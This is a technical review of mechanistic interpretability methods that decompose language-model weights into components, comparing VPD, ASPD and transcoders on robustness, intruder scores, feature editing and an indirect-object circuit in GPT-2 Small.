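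He then kept only the subcomponent whose label mentioned German alone, and fine-tuned a single number. The best solution reversed the subcomponent's sign. With about four German tokens of training data, this edit raised the loss on German to 10.8, equivalent to guessing evenly among all tokens in the vocabulary, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1. The LoRAs that adjusted every matrix needed 32 tokens to do as well. The single-number edit also left French and Spanish almost untouched, while the LoRAs, trained with the same incomplete specification, usually damaged them. A LoRA limited to the matrix containing the German subcomponent still damaged the other languages, so choosing the right matrix was not enough to prevent the damage.

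The researcher admits that the comparison of training data is misleading, because the decomposition had already processed a lot of German text, and he had used examples from it to label the subcomponents. He also chose the single subcomponent after seeing what went wrong with the 16. The edit still damaged the model's Italian, and a closer look suggested that the label was incomplete because the subcomponent was not specific to German.

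A commenter asked whether the result was surprising, since an SAE would also have seen plenty of German and might have worked as well. The researcher replied that there was no obvious equivalent, because an SAE's directions are not pieces of the weights. He said one could steer the model with an SAE latent but he had not tried it, so the objection remains unresolved. The experiment shows that this subcomponent is useful for intervening on the model's German, but not that a weight decomposition was necessary to find a way to do so. Neither the experiment nor the comparisons with transcoders come from an independent group.

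### How easily the decomposition breaks

VPD was designed so that, if its importances are right, removing any combination of unimportant subcomponents changes the output little. Its most serious weakness is that it falls short of this. The researchers tested the property by giving the adversary increasing numbers of steps to find damaging masks and measuring how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's.

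| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With 20 steps, the model's text still makes some sense, but by 160 steps its predictions are much worse than guessing. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so a value of 40.2 means the masked model assigns high probability to wrong tokens. The adversary causes this by removing only subcomponents that VPD had marked as unimportant.

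Noise from unused circuits is probably not the whole explanation, because the adversary had to use the same mask settings for all 128 texts in the batch. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is "not as adversarially robust as we would like", and suspect that improving the search for damaging masks and the predictions of importance could give much better results. It is still unclear whether explanations of single prompts can be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

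The attribution graphs are also incomplete explanations, because they record how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular prompt but not the rule governing that influence. The researchers therefore distinguish them from computational graphs, which would let someone calculate the output without running the model. The connections also rely on gradients, so saturated attention can distort them.

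MLP layers are the hardest part of a model to explain. Unlike a transcoder, VPD keeps the original neurons, so it is faithful to the architecture but leaves the neurons' nonlinear steps unexplained. A subcomponent in an MLP layer's output matrix receives input from many neurons, and each neuron may combine many subcomponents of the input matrix nonlinearly.

These combinations may be manageable, because unrelated circuits that interacted strongly at the same neurons would disrupt each other, so training should discourage such interactions. The researchers roughly estimated the interactions by checking which subcomponents connect to the same neurons and respond strongly on the same tokens. They found quite a few strong interactions, but many were between members of the same cluster or involved a small number of subcomponents that interact with almost everything. Their measure does not show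 how much any of these interactions affects the model's output.

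## Weight components tied to activation features

Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) chooses its components by checking how removing them affects the network's final output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that the choice should also depend on the activations inside the network. The paper's method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), learns activation features and weight components together and pairs each component with one feature. If it works, researchers would not have to choose between features and mechanisms.

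### One matrix, many decompositions

Cao and colleagues start from the fact that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions. This is true even of a 2 × 2 matrix that leaves its input unchanged:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

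Both sums equal the matrix exactly, and each consists of two rank-one matrices, so only the inputs give a reason to prefer one sum. If every input lies along one of the two axes, the first sum needs only one of its pieces per input, while the second needs both. The reverse is true if every input lies along a diagonal.

Narrow data can also leave the choice of components open. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposed a language model using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The components reproduced the model's output on both prompts, but removing any of them badly damaged its predictions on other text. Training had not constrained what the components did in directions that the two prompts don't use.

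A network may still have definite mechanisms. In an online discussion of Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, an earlier method by Bushnaq and colleagues, one participant argued that there is a particular set of vectors in parameter space that each implement one circuit. That could be true even if nobody can identify the set from the weights alone.

VPD also uses more than the weights, because it judges a component's importance on real inputs. In the 2 × 2 example, it would prefer the same sum as ASPD. However, VPD relies on the final output after removing components, while ASPD relies on activations close to the matrix.

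### A latent that switches on a component

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $y=Wx$. In ASPD, component $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$, as in VPD. What is new is the switch. An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a nearby residual stream activation $r$ and computes the activity $s_c(r)$ of each latent. Component $c$ is on when latent $c$ is active:

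$$\hat y=\sum_c \mathbb{1}[s_c(r)>0]\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c$$

The term in square brackets counts as 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. Training minimises a weighted sum of two reconstruction losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r-d(s(r))\rVert^2$$

The first makes the active components reproduce the matrix's output. The second makes a decoder $d$ reconstruct the residual stream activation from the same latents, so the latents also form an ordinary SAE dictionary. The encoder keeps about 32 latents active per token on average.

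Ideally, Cao and colleagues would measure how removing each component affects each feature, or the reverse, and penalise components that affect many features. With 36,864 features and as many components, that would mean checking about 1.36 billion pairs at every training step. Using a shared latent avoids these checks by building in the assumption that each component belongs to one feature.

Cao and colleagues use the residual stream to switch components on because using the matrix's own input left most components almost always off in some cases. But the residual stream also contains features that the matrix does not use, and a latent can switch on a component for one of them. The researchers assume that such a component will end up with small weights.

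### The transcoder as a special case

A transcoder trained on one matrix fits the same formula. It drops the activation loss, uses the matrix's input for the switch ($r=x$), and uses a single vector both to decide whether a component is on and to read the input. Each component's activity is then

$$\mathbb{1}[v_c^\top x>0]\,(v_c^\top x)=\text{ReLU}(v_c^\top x)$$

If $v_c$ is (2, −1), an input of (1, 1) gives 1, and the component writes $u_c$. An input of (0, 1) gives −1, so the component is off. Adding up the components gives

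$$\hat y=\sum_c\text{ReLU}(v_c^\top x)\,u_c$$

This is the transcoder formula without its offsets. The encoder vectors are the directions that components read, and the decoder vectors are the directions they write. ASPD is more general because the direction that switches a component on can differ from the one it reads.

Cao and colleagues conclude that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method. Their algebra is correct, and it weakens the contrast between the two families, since a transcoder latent and a VPD subcomponent are both rank-one matrices that can be switched on or off. But VPD also requires that its subcomponents and a remainder add up to the network's weights, and that removing unimportant subcomponents preserve the output. Neither a transcoder nor ASPD has to meet these conditions, so neither would count as a parameter decomposition under Bushnaq and colleagues' definition.

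ASPD's training uses only the activations and the matrix's output, so it cannot distinguish the three networks in the earlier picture-and-caption example.

The correspondence also holds only for a single matrix. The latents of an ordinary transcoder still have the form of rank-one matrices, but they can't be components of a single matrix because the transcoder replaces an entire MLP layer.

### Scores on three models

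Cao and colleagues compared ASPD, a single-matrix transcoder, VPD, and VPD with the internal loss added. They decomposed the input matrix of the first MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, an MLP output matrix in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and an attention output matrix in the middle of Qwen3 8B. Each method used 24,576 components for GPT-2 Small and 36,864 for each of the other two models, and was trained on 2 billion tokens.

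The researchers used three measures. The intruder score is the share of correct answers in intruder detection, where guessing gives 0.2. Overlap measures how much two components respond to the same tokens, and lower is better. For the matching score, they trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and found the SAE feature that each component affected most. A language model rated how similar the component and the feature were in meaning, from 1 to 3. The score is the average rating minus the average for random pairs. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

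| Measure and model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD with internal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, GPT-2 Small | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.03 |
| Intruder, Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Intruder, Qwen3 8B | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.02 |
| Overlap, GPT-2 Small | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
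| Overlap, Gemma 2 2B | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.14 ± 0.00 |
| Overlap, Qwen3 8B | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.00 | 0.18 ± 0.00 | 0.24 ± 0.01 |
| Matching, GPT-2 Small | 1.02 ± 0.14 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.31 ± 0.11 | 0.45 ± 0.13 |
| Matching, Gemma 2 2B | 0.30 ± 0.11 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | −0.02 ± 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.12 |
| Matching, Qwen3 8B | 0.61 ± 0.14 | 0.64 ± 0.15 | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.10 ± 0.14 |

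On Gemma, ASPD scores 0.62 on the intruder test and VPD scores 0.20, which is the chance level. ASPD's lead over the transcoder is less consistent. On the intruder test, ASPD is far ahead on Gemma, but the two are about equal on Qwen. Their matching scores are too close to separate on any of the models.

The intruder score is also weak evidence about ASPD's weight components. A component is active exactly when its latent is, so the test uses passages that activate a latent trained to reconstruct the residual stream. ASPD could therefore score well even if $u_cv_c^\top$ described the matrix's behavior poorly. The matching score is more informative because it depends on what a component writes. However, it compares components with SAE features, and whether those are the right units is part of the dispute between the two families.

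### Deleting components from the weights

The researchers also tested whether they could change chosen SAE features by editing the matrix. They deleted up to 50 components with the largest estimated effect on each feature and measured the chosen features' share of the total change in all features. The first number in the table is this share divided by the share from deleting the same number of random components, so 1 is no better than random, and the number in brackets is the share itself.

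| Features and model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD with internal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, GPT-2 Small | 3.1 ± 0.5 (0.040 ± 0.005) | 3.0 ± 0.7 (0.049 ± 0.010) | 0.9 ± 0.2 (0.017 ± 0.002) | 0.3 ± 0.2 (0.007 ± 0.004) |
| One, Gemma 2 2B | 2.7 ± 0.8 (0.013 ± 0.004) | 4.3 ± 1.1 (0.012 ± 0.004) | 0.5 ± 0.1 (0.004 ± 0.001) | 0.7 ± 0.2 (0.006 ± 0.001) |
| One, Qwen3 8B | 6.7 ± 0.9 (0.053 ± 0.006) | 2.5 ± 0.4 (0.050 ± 0.005) | 0.9 ± 0.2 (0.020 ± 0.003) | 1.1 ± 0.2 (0.021 ± 0.003) |
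| 1 to 50, GPT-2 Small | 2.8 ± 0.2 (0.022 ± 0.001) | 2.4 ± 0.3 (0.027 ± 0.003) | 0.9 ± 0.1 (0.015 ± 0.001) | 0.1 ± 0.1 (0.002 ± 0.001) |
| 1 to 50, Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 ± 0.2 (0.008 ± 0.001) | 4.0 ± 0.4 (0.008 ± 0.001) | 0.4 ± 0.0 (0.004 ± 0.000) | 0.5 ± 0.0 (0.004 ± 0.000) |
| 1 to 50, Qwen3 8B | 11.1 ± 0.6 (0.044 ± 0.002) | 2.0 ± 0.1 (0.039 ± 0.002) | 0.8 ± 0.0 (0.017 ± 0.001) | 0.9 ± 0.1 (0.015 ± 0.001) |

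ASPD and the transcoder clearly did better than VPD here. But even ASPD's best share is 0.053, so about 95% of the measured change was in features the researchers had not chosen. On Qwen, ASPD's share is almost the same as the transcoder's. ASPD's ratio is much higher mainly because deleting random ASPD components changed the chosen features less.

Cao and colleagues also measured the changes only on tokens where the chosen features were active, so their scores would not reflect harm to other text. Such harm is likely because training adjusts an ASPD component only on the tokens where it is on, while deleting it from the matrix affects every token.

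### The circuit for indirect objects

In a case study, Cao and colleagues trained ASPD on all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, with 442,368 components in total. They used the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Completing such sentences is called indirect object identification. Researchers had mapped the attention heads involved in this task in 2022, and Cao and colleagues used that map to guide their search for the weight components inside the heads.

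A layer 3 head that detects repeated tokens writes through a component active on repeated names. A layer 5 induction head writes through a component active on tokens that appeared earlier in a repeating sequence. Both are among the strongest inputs to two components in a layer 8 head. Those two components respond to names and pronouns, and more strongly to repeated ones.

The layer 8 head attends from the final "to" back to the second "John". A query component for prepositions and a key component for names and pronouns contribute strongly to this attention, and deleting both from the weights greatly reduced it. The head's output then leads later heads to attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The researchers checked several of the component labels with artificial prompts. For example, when they repeated random sequences of tokens, the layer 5 component was far more active on the second copy.

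These results show that ASPD can find parts of a known circuit inside the weights of particular heads, which is more detail than the original map had. They are weaker evidence that it can discover an unknown circuit. The deletions tested whether attention patterns changed, not whether the model still answered "Mary". Some components were also too broad: ASPD found one for tokens that follow a name, but none for tokens that follow "John" and none specific to "Mary". Cao and colleagues also found many similar components, only a few of which mattered, and suspect that feature splitting is the cause.

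In this experiment, one set of latents determines which components are active in a layer's query, key and value matrices. Components with the same number therefore respond to the same tokens and get the same label, which may not reflect differences in how the matrices use the information.

### Interpretability without the removal test

Cao and colleagues left out VPD's two requirements because adding them to the transcoder made it worse. Requiring the components to add up to the matrix lowered the transcoder's intruder score from 0.54 to 0.45 on GPT-2, from 0.29 to 0.24 on Gemma and from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen. Requiring the model's output to stay the same when inactive components were randomly removed gave scores of 0.18, 0.24 and 0.22 on the three models, in the same order, all close to chance.

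The conditions meant to make VPD faithful may account for some of its low scores, but they don't explain them fully. Dropping the removal requirement from VPD with the internal loss raised its score only to 0.30 on Gemma and 0.27 on Qwen, and lowered it on GPT-2. Cao and colleagues still think the requirement is valuable.

Without it, ASPD can accept decompositions that VPD would reject. For example, suppose the earlier network, which multiplies its input by 3, has three inputs in its data. Three components equal to 3, each switched on for one input, give an internal loss of zero. But the components add up to 9, and subtracting any one of them from the weight leaves 0, so the network fails on all three inputs. Cao and colleagues do not report how well ASPD's output holds up when arbitrary combinations of inactive components are removed, so ASPD's better interpretability is not evidence that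 it is as faithful as VPD.

They also ran the VPD baseline themselves, on single matrices, whereas VPD's developers had decomposed a whole model at once. When they ignored importances below 0.1, as the developers had, VPD's score on GPT-2 rose from 0.37 to 0.53, about equal to the transcoder's, but its scores were still only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. VPD with the internal loss scored 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen, clearly above chance but well below ASPD.

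Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with the original VPD in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. When they applied it to one matrix of GPT-2 Small, it stopped improving before it was accurate enough to compare with other methods. It became usable once they trained it to match the matrix's own output instead of the model's final output. This makes it less likely that a mistake by Cao and colleagues explains their poor results, but neither group had the VPD developers' experience in tuning the method.

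Bushnaq and colleagues had described parameter decomposition in May 2026 as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". They do not appear to have replied publicly to Cao and colleagues' comparison.

The best evidence on their side comes from Vigouroux and Sharkey; Sharkey also helped develop VPD. They kept the adversarial removal test but decomposed only the parts of a model that matter for chosen inputs, leaving everything else in the remainder. In a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 Small, they found 248 subcomponents for the numpy and pandas prompts. Removing the ones specific to those prompts erased the completions "np" and "pd" but barely changed predictions on over 100,000 tokens of general text. After they swapped the write directions in two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np".

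Training on the final output can work through 12 layers, at least for two memorised phrases. But the narrow target affects which units the method finds. In a smaller model, it found 77 subcomponents for the two prompts, while the full decomposition had 1,708 active on them. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that pieces that always act together on the chosen inputs can merge into one.

### Other ways to combine weights and activations

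Yan and colleagues use activations to decide which errors in a decomposition matter. Their method writes a matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, so each rank-one piece reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. When they fitted the product to the weights alone, with 75% fewer nonzero entries than the original, it differed from a GPT-2 matrix by 36.6%. When they fitted it to the matrix's output on real text, it differed by 41.5%, but the model's predictions stayed closer to those of the original model. This supports Cao and colleagues' view that the weights alone are a poor guide.

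Yan and colleagues also applied the method to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, where it needed fewer connections than a transcoder or VPD to account for the same behaviour. Counting connections favours their method because the other methods' pieces usually read from and write to every coordinate. Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so a piece that uses few of them is not necessarily simpler. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues have decomposed a whole model larger than GPT-2 Small.

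In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) work out the roles of existing SAE features from the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, without any activation data. They criticise the assumption that every SAE feature has a semantic explanation. If they are right, pairing a weight component with a feature will not always explain the component.

VPD's developers would prefer to derive the features from the components. Goodfire, where several of them work, argues that a parameter decomposition already implies a way of dividing up activations. In a toy model of superposition, the components recovered the directions of the features. In GPT-2, VPD's components matched SAE features in meaning better than random pairs did, but much less well than ASPD's. Cao and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether the poor match is due to the components or the SAE features.
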